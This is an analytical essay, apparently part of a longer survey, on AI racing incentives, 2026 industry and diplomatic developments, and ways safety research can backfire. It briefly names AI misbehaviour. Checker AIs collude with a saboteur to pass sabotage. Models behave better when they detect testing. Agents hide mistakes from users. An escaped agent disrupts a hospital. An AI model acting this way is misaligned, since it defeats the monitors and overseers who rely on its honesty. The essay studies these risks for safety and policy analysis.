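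The model assumes that the first team to finish gets everything, but real companies release many AI systems. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, though some safety work makes a product more useful. It assumes that everyone knows exactly how dangerous each safety level is and covers only information about capability, but information about the danger itself might also make teams more careful.

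The most important assumption is probably that teams can't make binding agreements. With a lead of 0.3 again but *e* at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the race is worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to its rival. If both could commit to complete safety, the leader would still win, and the outcome would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the rival. Knowing each other's capabilities would then do no harm. Armstrong and colleagues caution that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

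This complicates Hendrycks's hope that better forecasts would keep companies from overestimating their rivals and rushing as a result. In the model, a leader that learns its rival is far behind can choose complete safety, but a leader that learns the race is close takes more risk. Forecasts of rivals' progress are therefore safer when companies also have a way to make agreements.

### Competitive pressure in 2026

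In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Similarly, the leading team in the racing model takes precautions only in proportion to its lead.

In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on governments to support a global slowdown of automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). People who work at these companies have an interest in blaming competition for their employers' choices, so the statement alone is weak evidence. Anthropic's revised policy is stronger evidence because it changed what the company had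 committed to do.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development among democratic countries, and seeking agreement with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also thought research itself was unlikely to slow. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

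Eleven weeks later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and on 30 November their leaders made new appeals. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would include speed limits on using AI to improve itself.

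Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called this a substantial delay in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the delay was not a response to any incident, unlike the pauses at both companies after the summer's incidents.

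Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date or the new one. The blog accepts that the company probably did delay something, because its prospectus for investors had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. But Anthropic released new models in September and November, so the delay hadn't yet cost it much business. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, with an exemption for safety work. Even perfect records of computation couldn't verify that promise, because whether Anthropic keeps it depends on what the work is for.

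Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety. In his "race to the top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it, and other companies copy it to avoid losing recruits. OpenAI's promise to match the evaluators suggests that companies do sometimes copy each other's precautions. But a strong competitor also pushes the others to move faster, as the blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The race to the top is therefore least plausible when the practice to be copied is delaying development.

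### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In late September, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. The two governments, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), planned another exchange for November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the channel. It is unclear whether that exchange took place or whether the channel works yet.

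Bessent later said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The week Bessent described the agreement, the US moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The agreement and the restriction are compatible, since rivals can compete over chips while trying to avoid an accidental war. But the talks hadn't visibly slowed either country's development of AI.

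A warning channel between the US and China could still reduce risk without slowing AI development in either country. If an AI agent escaped from one country and shut down a hospital in the other, a prompt call might keep the second government from treating the accident as an attack. The policy specialist Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and probably assign technical staff. Without these arrangements, the channel might go unused in the kind of emergency it was meant for.

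### When cooperation becomes collusion

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety testing and sharing information about threats lawful. An agreement between rivals to produce less carries much more legal risk, because it is close to the core of what competition law forbids.

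Critics also suspect that the leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford compliance costs that would burden small ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race. The racing model generally supports having fewer teams, and even encouraging them to merge, but it doesn't answer this objection because it leaves out how the winner might abuse its power.

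Legislators could partly answer the objection by setting the limits themselves and applying the most expensive rules only to developers of the most capable models. They would still need advice from people who don't work for the companies. A private agreement between companies may be faster, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies are trying to prevent a disaster or protect their market.

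AI systems might also collude against the people overseeing them. Suppose a company has two AI systems check every change to its software, and each independently catches 90% of sabotage. Only 1% gets past both. If the checkers collude with the saboteur, all of it could get through. The attack on Hugging Face showed that large numbers of agents can organise themselves without being asked. Dafoe and colleagues had already warned that cooperative skills can help a group exclude others, and that some are closely related to coercion. For example, an agent that can make believable promises can probably make believable threats too.

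Making AI agents better at cooperating in general is therefore a doubtful way to reduce risk. Researchers can instead study whether agents report each other's misconduct, whether checkers from different developers collude less, and how to keep agents' messages readable to people.

### What research can add to diplomacy

Sharing warnings and testing models together are the safest forms of cooperation to encourage, because they require relatively few resources and leave companies free to compete. But they do little to reduce the pressure to move fast. Binding limits on development could reduce that pressure directly, but each company needs to know that the others are complying, and an agreement that only honest companies follow could leave the least careful company in the lead.

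Diplomats can negotiate limits on training, but they need engineers to make those limits verifiable. Engineers have to work out how to measure a training run without exposing trade secrets, how to find undeclared chips, and how to tell an escaped agent from a deliberate attack. Negotiators can also use models such as Armstrong and colleagues' to decide what to disclose, since revealing who is ahead may be harmful until both sides can commit to precautions. This work doesn't make governments willing to agree, but verification tools may take years to develop, so researchers probably need to start before governments ask for them.

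## How well-meant safety work can raise risk

Tools for verifying an AI agreement could help governments trust each other, but could also make them overconfident. If inspectors rely on a monitoring system with a hidden weakness, a government might allow a training run it would otherwise have banned. The case for indirect work assumes that improving a safety-related factor lowers total risk. This assumption can fail if the same work makes something else worse, or if people respond by taking more risks.

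Safety work can do harm by making AI systems more capable, speeding up their release, persuading people that a system is safer than it is, or taking staff and money from better uses. Avoiding one of these harms doesn't prevent the others. For instance, a researcher who takes care not to make models more capable may still speed up their release.

### Making AI systems more capable

Safety research can also make AI more capable, an effect known as a capabilities externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with a graph that compares the safety and general capability of three imaginary models, using invented scores.

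| Model | Safety score | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| A (the starting point) | 50 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 65 |

B and C look equally good on safety scores alone, but C is also more capable, which could help it avoid accidents or make it more destructive in the wrong hands. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore regard B as a clearer improvement than C, which is reasonable if the safety score measures something other than capability. They want researchers to measure both safety and capability, and to improve safety relative to capability, ideally without increasing capability at all.

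Work on making models truthful could raise risk by also making them more capable. A truthful model needs accurate beliefs, appropriate confidence in them, and honesty in reporting them. Accuracy is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on the other two. They are also wary of training models on users' preferences, because users prefer smarter models. This criticism applies to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer.

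Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, thinks it would be a mistake to avoid all safety work that has capability benefits. Companies can't sell a model that keeps failing or confidently saying false things, so almost any method that fixes these problems in practice also makes AI more valuable. Ruling out such methods would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about this side effect, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, or at most about five weeks over ten years. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes his reasoning and argues that the harm is much greater than it appears.

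If capability doubles every year, a method that adds 10% brings every later milestone forward by about seven weeks, so the head start doesn't compound over time, as some worry it would. The effect could be larger if the advance also attracts investment. Hendrycks gives the example of ChatGPT, which he says arrived far earlier partly because of an alignment team's work on RLHF, and was followed by billions of dollars of investment in AI. Christiano blames the way OpenAI released it, since Anthropic had trained a very similar system and used it for research with almost no publicity. He is probably right that the free public release caused most of the excitement, but researchers who publish a useful method can't control who builds a product with it.

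Christiano also questions maximising the ratio of safety to capability. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety and no capability, while another produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. The first has the better ratio, but if a unit of capability cancels *X* units of safety, the second is worth 10 − *X* and is the better choice unless *X* is more than 9. Hendrycks replies that competition and wishful thinking make people bad at judging such trade-offs, so they should aim for minimal externalities. That rule is sensible when the available projects are about equally useful, but otherwise it could exclude the most valuable ones.

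Hendrycks and Mazeika anticipate a related objection, that researchers must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. They answer that plenty of neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build better models and then study those. Waiting is harder for researchers who want AI systems to do some of the safety research. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* notes that current systems are bad at philosophy and at reasoning where there is no ground truth, and argues that the bottlenecks for alignment are also bottlenecks for capabilities.

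### Bringing forward a release

Even model B could increase risk if a company releases it sooner because of its better safety score. Hendrycks accepts that companies are more likely to use systems they consider safe, but thinks this effect matters far less than work that directly improves capabilities.

David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, is more worried. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he describes a "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to be very tempting before it becomes trustworthy. The developer keeps the profit but shares the risk with everyone else. Krueger imagines a developer making a billion dollars from a system with a one in a million chance of killing everybody. With about 8 billion people alive, that is about 8,000 expected deaths, but the developer's own chance of dying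 is only one in a million.

Wei Dai's *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) explains how solving one problem can make another more dangerous. A problem is *legible* if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back a release, and *illegible* otherwise. Suppose managers can see that a model gives dangerous medical advice and won't release it until this is fixed, but don't realise that it also behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. Researchers need three years to fix this hidden problem. If the medical advice takes four years to fix, both problems are solved before release. If outside researchers help to fix the medical advice in one year, the company releases the model with the hidden problem unsolved.

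Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have low or even negative value, and that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it. One commenter distrusts any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others might respond badly, and suggests tackling the bad response instead. Dai replies that people could defend capabilities research the same way. He also acknowledges Christiano's view that work on a legible problem may build skills for solving a more obscure one.

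The argument depends on the company waiting to release the model. If it would release the model with both problems anyway, fixing either one is a benefit. Researchers should therefore be most wary of fixing problems that are holding back a release.

### Taking more risks with a safer system

*Risk compensation* occurs when people respond to a safety improvement by behaving more dangerously. For example, some people object to building shelters against nuclear winter because the shelters might make governments more willing to go to war. Ord said in 2020 that riskier behaviour normally cancels only part of a safety gain, except when a measure looks far safer than it is.

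Suppose a company gives an AI agent 1,000 tasks a month, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident. It then installs a safeguard that halves the risk per task.

| Situation | Risk per task the company believes in | Real risk per task | Tasks per month | Accidents expected per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| The company understands the safeguard | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1,500 | 0.75 |
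| The company greatly overrates the safeguard | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |

In the middle row, extra use cancels half the benefit. In the bottom row, managers think they have cut accidents to 0.5 a month when they have raised them to 2.5.

The economist Phil Trammell shows in *Notes on risk compensation* that a safety improvement can backfire even when everyone understands the risk. In his model, a company chooses how capable an AI system to deploy, *C*, after others have done an amount of safety work, *S*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*). The company values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. It maximises:

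(*C* + *k*) × e^(−*C*/*S*)

The best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* − *k* is negative. The table shows what happens when safety work doubles from 2 to 4.

| Value of *k* | Risk before | Risk after, if *C* stays the same | Risk after the company responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (life without AI is worse than catastrophe) | 78% | 53% | 71% |
| 0 (they are equally bad) | 63% | 39% | 63% |
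| 1 (life without AI is better) | 39% | 22% | 53% |

The bottom row has the most realistic assumptions about what people want, and in that row the extra safety work increases the risk. When the system is dangerous, the company has a lot to lose, so it deploys a fairly weak one. Safety work makes the company willing to risk deploying a more capable system.

However, the company can respond this way only if it was holding back. If it already deploys the most capable system it can build, extra safety work reduces the risk. In the bottom row, a limit of *C* = 1 would keep the risk at 22%. When a commenter argued that AI companies weren't holding back, Trammell largely agreed but thought this could well change. That change may have begun in 2026, when Anthropic delayed training its next model to improve security and alignment. Better safety methods might have shortened that delay.

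According to Trammell's summary, the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies in various fields found little or no such compensation, though the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR, the American car racing series. Trammell suggests this is because racing drivers gain much more than ordinary drivers from going slightly faster. He also cautions that studies may miss some compensation, because drivers can take a long time to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits.

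Aviation shows that the effect can change over time. If aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. But once planes were safe enough for widespread use, further improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight. Overall, the evidence supports Ord's view for ordinary users, who gain little by being reckless. The evidence is less reassuring about AI companies in a race, because their incentives are closer to those of NASCAR drivers.

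### Trusting a safeguard too much

*False assurance* is a belief that something is safer than it is. It can lead people to stop looking for danger, which can cause harm even if nobody uses a system more often or releases it earlier. The favourable survey at Snorre A could have had this effect on anyone who took it as evidence that the platform was well run.

The Edinburgh Futures Institute gives the example of pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they routinely failed to detect dangerously low levels in patients with darker skin. The device is useful on average, but it can harm a patient whose doctor trusts a falsely normal reading. That doctor might send the patient home, whereas without a reading they might have examined the patient more closely.

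AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published an opinion piece arguing that attempts to program safety into AI models offer only a "safety veneer". It points out that more reliable software isn't necessarily safer, because harm also depends on how people and other systems interact with it. This is a good reason not to treat a model's safety features as proof that a hospital or bank can use it safely, but it doesn't show that the features are useless.

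Hendrycks and Mazeika agreed that the field should guard against a false sense of security, but they saw little reason to hold back safety research on those grounds, because many companies in 2022 had no credible safety effort. Trammell suggests that testing models for dangerous behaviour can correct overconfidence. But tests can also create overconfidence if they miss a serious problem, as Anthropic's did before its 2026 incidents.

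### Displacing better work

Successful safety work can also increase risk by taking the place of more effective work. Suppose a project reduces risk by 0.2 percentage points but wins a grant that would otherwise have gone to a team able to reduce it by 0.5. Risk is then 0.3 points higher than if the project had never applied. The harm is hard to notice because the researchers can point to a real achievement, while nobody sees what the other team would have done.

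Ord considers this the easiest way for someone's life's work to have a negative effect. Before writing *The Precipice*, he checked whether someone else should write it instead. Dai's unease about legible problems began in a similar way, when he felt bad, without knowing why, that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had long wanted more philosophers in the field, but he realised he wanted them to work on problems that others were overlooking.

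Displacement can also happen inside a company. If outside researchers publish free safety tools, managers may cut their own safety team and spend the savings on making models more capable. This is less likely if the outsiders do work that no company would have paid for.

### Postponing failure until AI is more powerful

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that preventing failures could itself be dangerous. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling eventually. Without it she might break a few bones, while with it she might die. Their argument about AI has four premises:

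1. A serious AI failure, such as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen sooner or later.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
3. Safety work makes AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people shouldn't do the safety work. It doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, since clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. Cappelen and his co-authors present the argument as a puzzle. They expect most people to find its conclusion implausible, and they invite readers to work out which premise is wrong.

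Suppose an AI system would fail in two years and kill 20,000 people, and that the potential death toll doubles every year. A safety measure that delays the failure by three years raises the toll to 160,000. If the measure also has some chance of preventing the failure, that chance must be above 87.5% for the expected toll to fall below 20,000. So the argument can have some force even if failure isn't certain, as long as the potential damage grows quickly. But damage can't double forever. The authors accept that if there is a maximum, the argument applies only until AI can cause that much damage. They doubt there is one, because an AI system could do worse than kill everyone.

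Optimists reject the first premise. If the chance of failure is 10% every year, failure is almost certain within 50 years. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves each year, the chance that failure ever happens is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving this way. Safeguards depend on fallible people and equipment, and each improvement may be harder than the last, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the board. Even if safeguards are usually good enough, a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will become nearly perfect, but they don't show that failure is certain.

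Another reply is that the argument covers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. If you can save only the village, saving it makes the first disaster larger, because the town is now the first place destroyed. But saving the village is clearly right, since the town and city are lost either way. They respond that with AI the later disasters aren't certain, and that the loss of the village might prompt the town to protect itself.

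The argument therefore depends largely on whether an early failure would make people stop or take more care. McDonnell Douglas didn't fix its cargo door properly after the Windsor incident, but the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause some of its work. That attack killed nobody, so developers can sometimes learn from incidents far milder than the failures in the argument. If developers just repair the fault and carry on, an early disaster kills people without making the next one less likely.

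The second premise is doubtful for some safety work. The authors accept that measures that limit damage may be worthwhile even if they allow AI to become more powerful before it fails. Handles on the rock face would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them if she fell. A reliable way to shut down an AI system might work similarly. The delayed-failure argument is most convincing against work that prevents the small failures that discourage further development but does nothing about the larger ones.

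### Depending on who uses the work

A technical method can also do exactly what its inventor intended and still cause harm because of who uses it. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) tells researchers who hope to avoid worrying about corporate ethics or geopolitics that no field of technical work, including alignment and technical safety, is certain to help humanity.

Critch argues that anyone can misuse an advance in safety. A model that obeys its user's intentions can help that user build an unsafe AI system. Methods for controlling models also help companies release products and build internal tools faster, so alignment research almost always speeds up AI development. He doesn't think this is always bad, and he welcomed the quick release of GPT-4 because it helped the public begin to deal with AI. Delay can also be dangerous if computing power builds up in the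 meantime and a new AI system can suddenly use it.

Suppose a researcher invents a way to detect whether an AI model is secretly disobeying instructions. A careful company could use it to find a dangerous model and cancel its release, but a dictator could also use it to make sure an AI surveillance system stays loyal. The method works equally well in both cases, so no technical test could show whether it will lower or raise risk.

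A critic replied that most safety researchers claim only that their work is likely to help. Critch's argument is compatible with that weaker claim, but his examples show that whether the claim is true depends on who will adopt the work. His main evidence is many years of conversations and observation, which can reveal ways research goes wrong but not how often it does.

If Critch is right, researchers have a strong reason to care about safety culture, law and the balance of power, since these help determine what people do with technical advances. But the effects of work on those conditions also depend on who uses it. Better forecasts can help a government avoid a war or choose the best moment to start one, and better computer security can protect a dictator's AI models as well as a democracy's. Critch advises researchers to think through who will receive their ideas and what those people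 will do with them, but he offers no simple test for choosing a project. Thinking this through may be manageable for a tool that one company will use next year. It is much harder for a general improvement such as better forecasting, which could affect thousands of decisions by people the researcher will never meet.

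## Uncertainty about whether indirect effects help or harm

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people have no right to hope that the unforeseen effects of their actions are small, or that the good and bad ones even out. That would apply to a researcher who can't foresee who will use her work. Many ordinary acts affect which people will later be born, and those people affect others in turn, so the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Lenman used this to argue against *consequentialism*, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. A 2009 MIT OpenCourseWare teaching handout, *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, explains that, on Lenman's argument, if consequentialism is true, nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But he plainly did, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

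*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman's paper of the same title, objects that what matters is a separate question from whether people can reliably track it. This may save consequentialism, but it doesn't settle whether a researcher should publish.

### When unpredictable effects cancel out

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes the timing of other people's journeys. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does is then partly a result of helping the old lady.

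These effects don't actually cancel out. Suppose there are *n* independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. The average distance of their total from zero grows in proportion to √*n*, and is about 800 units for a million effects. If helping the old lady is worth one unit, the unforeseen effects almost certainly outweigh it, and helping her had a roughly even chance of making the world worse.

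But the effects can cancel out in *expected value*, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her. Neither story is more plausible, so the possibility of a dictator lowers the expected value of both choices equally. The choices then differ only in their foreseeable benefit, which favours helping. Greaves considers such cases of *simple* cluelessness harmless.

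Her argument relies on a *principle of indifference*, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, which can give contradictory answers. Suppose someone is about to take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the principle gives red a 50% chance. If they are red, blue, green and yellow, it gives red 25%. Greaves agrees that the principle fails in general, but thinks some restricted version must be true, since people rightly rely on it when predicting the toss of a coin they know nothing about. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails. Her reasoning is still convincing in the case of the old lady, because the two stories about the dictator match in every detail.

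### When the reasons don't match

Now suppose a research group is deciding whether to publish a benchmark that measures how often AI agents hide mistakes from their users. Publication will change which researchers meet at conferences, and perhaps which children they have. Those effects are as symmetrical as the old lady's, but these aren't:

| Possible effect of publishing | Change in risk | What it depends on |
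|---|---|---|
| Customers ask for the scores, and companies compete to improve them | Lower | Whether customers care about hidden mistakes |
| A bad score gives managers a reason to delay a release | Lower | Whether anyone with authority takes it seriously |
| Agents become more useful, which attracts investment in more capable ones | Higher | How far hidden mistakes are holding back sales |
| A good score reassures people although agents still hide mistakes the test misses | Higher | How closely the test resembles real work |
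| The group neglects a more dangerous problem | Higher | What its members would otherwise have done |

Counting the rows doesn't show whether the benchmark helps or harms overall, because the effects differ in size and likelihood. There is also no reason to think the effects cancel out, since each has its own mechanism and evidence, and not publishing wouldn't produce matching effects. If the benchmark is never published, for example, nobody can be falsely reassured by a good score on it.

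Greaves calls this *complex* cluelessness. It arises when there are reasons to expect one option's less foreseeable effects to be systematically better, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her main example is a charity that saves children's lives by distributing mosquito nets. Saving lives also affects population size, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. It is also uncertain whether the nets raise or lower the population, because parents may have fewer children when more of them survive.

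### How a range of probabilities can leave no ranking

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a *precise* credence might be 55% confident that the benchmark would help. Greaves explores the idea that mixed evidence calls instead for an *imprecise* credence, a set containing every probability that the evidence supports equally well.

Suppose the group thinks the chance that the benchmark helps could reasonably be anywhere from 40% to 70%, and has no grounds for picking one figure. Suppose also that the benchmark will either reduce risk by one unit or increase it by one unit. If *p* is the chance that it helps:

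Expected value = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

The expected value of publishing is −0.2 if *p* is 40% and +0.4 if *p* is 70%. Doing nothing is worth 0, so publishing is the worse choice at 40% and the better one at 70%.

The group's best choice depends on its decision rule. The last column of this table adds the option of direct work, fixing a specific fault in an AI model, which is worth +0.05 whatever the value of *p*.

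| Decision rule | Publish or do nothing? | Publish, fix the fault or do nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality: reject an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range | Either is permissible | Publishing and fixing the fault are both permissible |
| Restrictive rule: accept an option only if no alternative has a higher expected value at any probability in the range | Neither is permissible | None is permissible |
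| Worst-case rule (Γ-maxmin): choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest | Do nothing | Fix the fault |
| Best guess: choose one probability, here 55%, and maximise expected value | Publish | Publish |

Greaves prefers another rule, on which it is indeterminate whether publishing is permissible. She thinks this best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

Maximality permits both publishing and doing nothing, but it doesn't rank them as equally good. If they were equal, any small added benefit to one would make it better than the other. But if publishing had a side benefit worth an extra 0.1 units, its expected value would range from −0.1 to +0.5, and the two options would still be unranked.

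*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* includes the objection that the boundary between plausible and implausible probabilities is vague, so what maximality permits can depend on an arbitrary choice about where to draw it. If the group's lowest reasonable figure is 51%, it must publish rather than do nothing, but if the figure is 49%, it needn't, and nobody can judge probabilities that finely. A best guess has a similar weakness, since moving it from 51% to 49% also reverses the recommendation.

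### From mosquito nets to extinction

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen (2019) compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves a young child's life for about $4,500, with Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 on a special experience for one seriously ill child. He argues that a donor who cares impartially about all consequences, has imprecise credences and follows maximality needn't prefer the malaria charity, even though most people would say it does more good.

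His reason is that saving lives could slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction through its effects on population, the environment and technology. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that estimate, a change in risk of one in ten million billion matters at least as much as one life. Nobody can rule out that mosquito nets increase the risk by more than that.

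Donors might respond by funding work on extinction risk itself. But Mogensen says there isn't good evidence that efforts to reduce dangers such as AI succeed, and he doesn't expect any soon. He therefore doubts that maximality requires anyone to support these efforts, though it could still permit donors to do so. Mogensen is inclined to believe that such donors' usual priorities are correct, but he can't find a decision theory that supports those priorities without understating the uncertainty.

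Maximality can also permit someone to turn down a guaranteed profit, an awkward consequence that Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Bet A pays $15 if some event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. Bet B pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. But if the chance of the event could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, each bet alone might have a positive or negative expected value, so maximality permits someone to decline both.

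Funders can avoid this mistake by judging projects together. Suppose the benchmark would do harm mainly if it didn't resemble real work. If a second team compared the benchmark's scores with agents' behaviour in real companies, the two projects might clearly be worth funding as a pair, even if neither clearly is alone.

### Effects nobody has thought of

The group's table lists only effects that someone has thought of. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that unforeseen effects pose a deeper problem. He uses *unawareness* to mean that people can't conceive of some possible outcomes and can describe others only vaguely. For example, "a misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which people keep 1% of the reachable universe and one in which they keep nothing. In his view, one option is better than another only if it has a higher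 expected value under every reasonable way of filling in these gaps.

DiGiovanni applies this to *AI control*, research on ways to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they try to. In three of the four long-run outcomes he considers, the future is permanently shaped by the values of rogue AI systems, benevolent people or malevolent people. The fourth covers everything else. He estimates that control research could lower the chance of the rogue AI outcome by up to two percentage points or raise it by up to one, for example by making companies complacent. It could lower the chance of the fourth outcome by 2.1 points or raise it by 2.6. He concludes that the research is better than doing nothing on some reasonable estimates and worse on others.

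DiGiovanni says he chose the exact numbers arbitrarily, because his point is that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. The example illustrates his conclusion but doesn't establish it. Someone who thinks complacency couldn't outweigh the benefits of control research would reject his estimate for the rogue outcome, and they would then have to argue about how companies behave.

DiGiovanni's case combines doubts about two kinds of robustness. *Outcome robustness* means that changing the targeted outcome would be good overall. He questions even whether it would be better for humans to colonise space than for misaligned AI systems to do so, partly because of possible contact with alien civilisations. *Implementation robustness* means that a project would change the outcome in the intended direction without causing comparable harm elsewhere.

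Doubts about aliens matter to someone who wants to do the most good for the whole universe, but someone who mainly wants people alive today to survive can ignore them. They also have little bearing on whether a benchmark reduces existential risk. Doubts about implementation are harder to dismiss, because complacency or faster development could increase that risk within a few years.

In a later essay that shares Greaves's title, *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that each newly discovered effect should change people's expectations about the undiscovered ones, which may not cancel out the way they do for the old lady. If the last four effects the group noticed were all harmful, it would be strange to assume that the rest balance exactly. People also don't notice effects at random. Researchers who enjoy building benchmarks may think of benefits more readily, while cautious colleagues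 may think of harms. This doesn't show that the unknown effects are bad on balance, but it removes the reason for assuming they sum to zero.

An objection to both Greaves and DiGiovanni is that ordinary decisions have the same features. Greaves acknowledges that choosing a job, having children and going to war all involve conflicting reasons that nobody can weigh precisely. Yet most people manage to decide, and she thinks constant paralysis over such choices is closer to an illness than to good judgement. DiGiovanni replies that people understand everyday choices much better and have often made them successfully, while those trying to improve the whole future have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions.

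The benchmark falls between these cases. Nobody has managed AI systems like these before, but people have seen companies respond to safety tests and can watch what happens next. Unawareness is therefore a stronger objection to confident claims about the distant future than to claims about the benchmark's effects over the next five years. The debate continues, and Tremlett and Aldred (2026) announced an essay competition that offered up to $50,000 for an original solution to cluelessness or a decisive critique of DiGiovanni's argument.

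### Sceptical stories and best guesses

Ord said in 2020 that people shouldn't always demand solutions that face no sceptical arguments. He thought they should ask whether an action would, more likely than not, help with one of the most important problems. His examples of fairly safe actions included renewing New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia, and developing technology to identify unknown diseases.

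Suppose the group estimates that the benchmark has a 65% chance of helping. A critic then describes a new way it could backfire, which has a 10% chance of turning a success into a failure. The chance that it helps falls to 0.65 × 0.9, or 58.5%, so publishing is still better than doing nothing. Two more independent objections of the same strength would lower the chance to about 47% and reverse the decision. Ord is right that the existence of a sceptical story settles little, but several good ones can matter. The group should also look just as hard for benefits it has missed.

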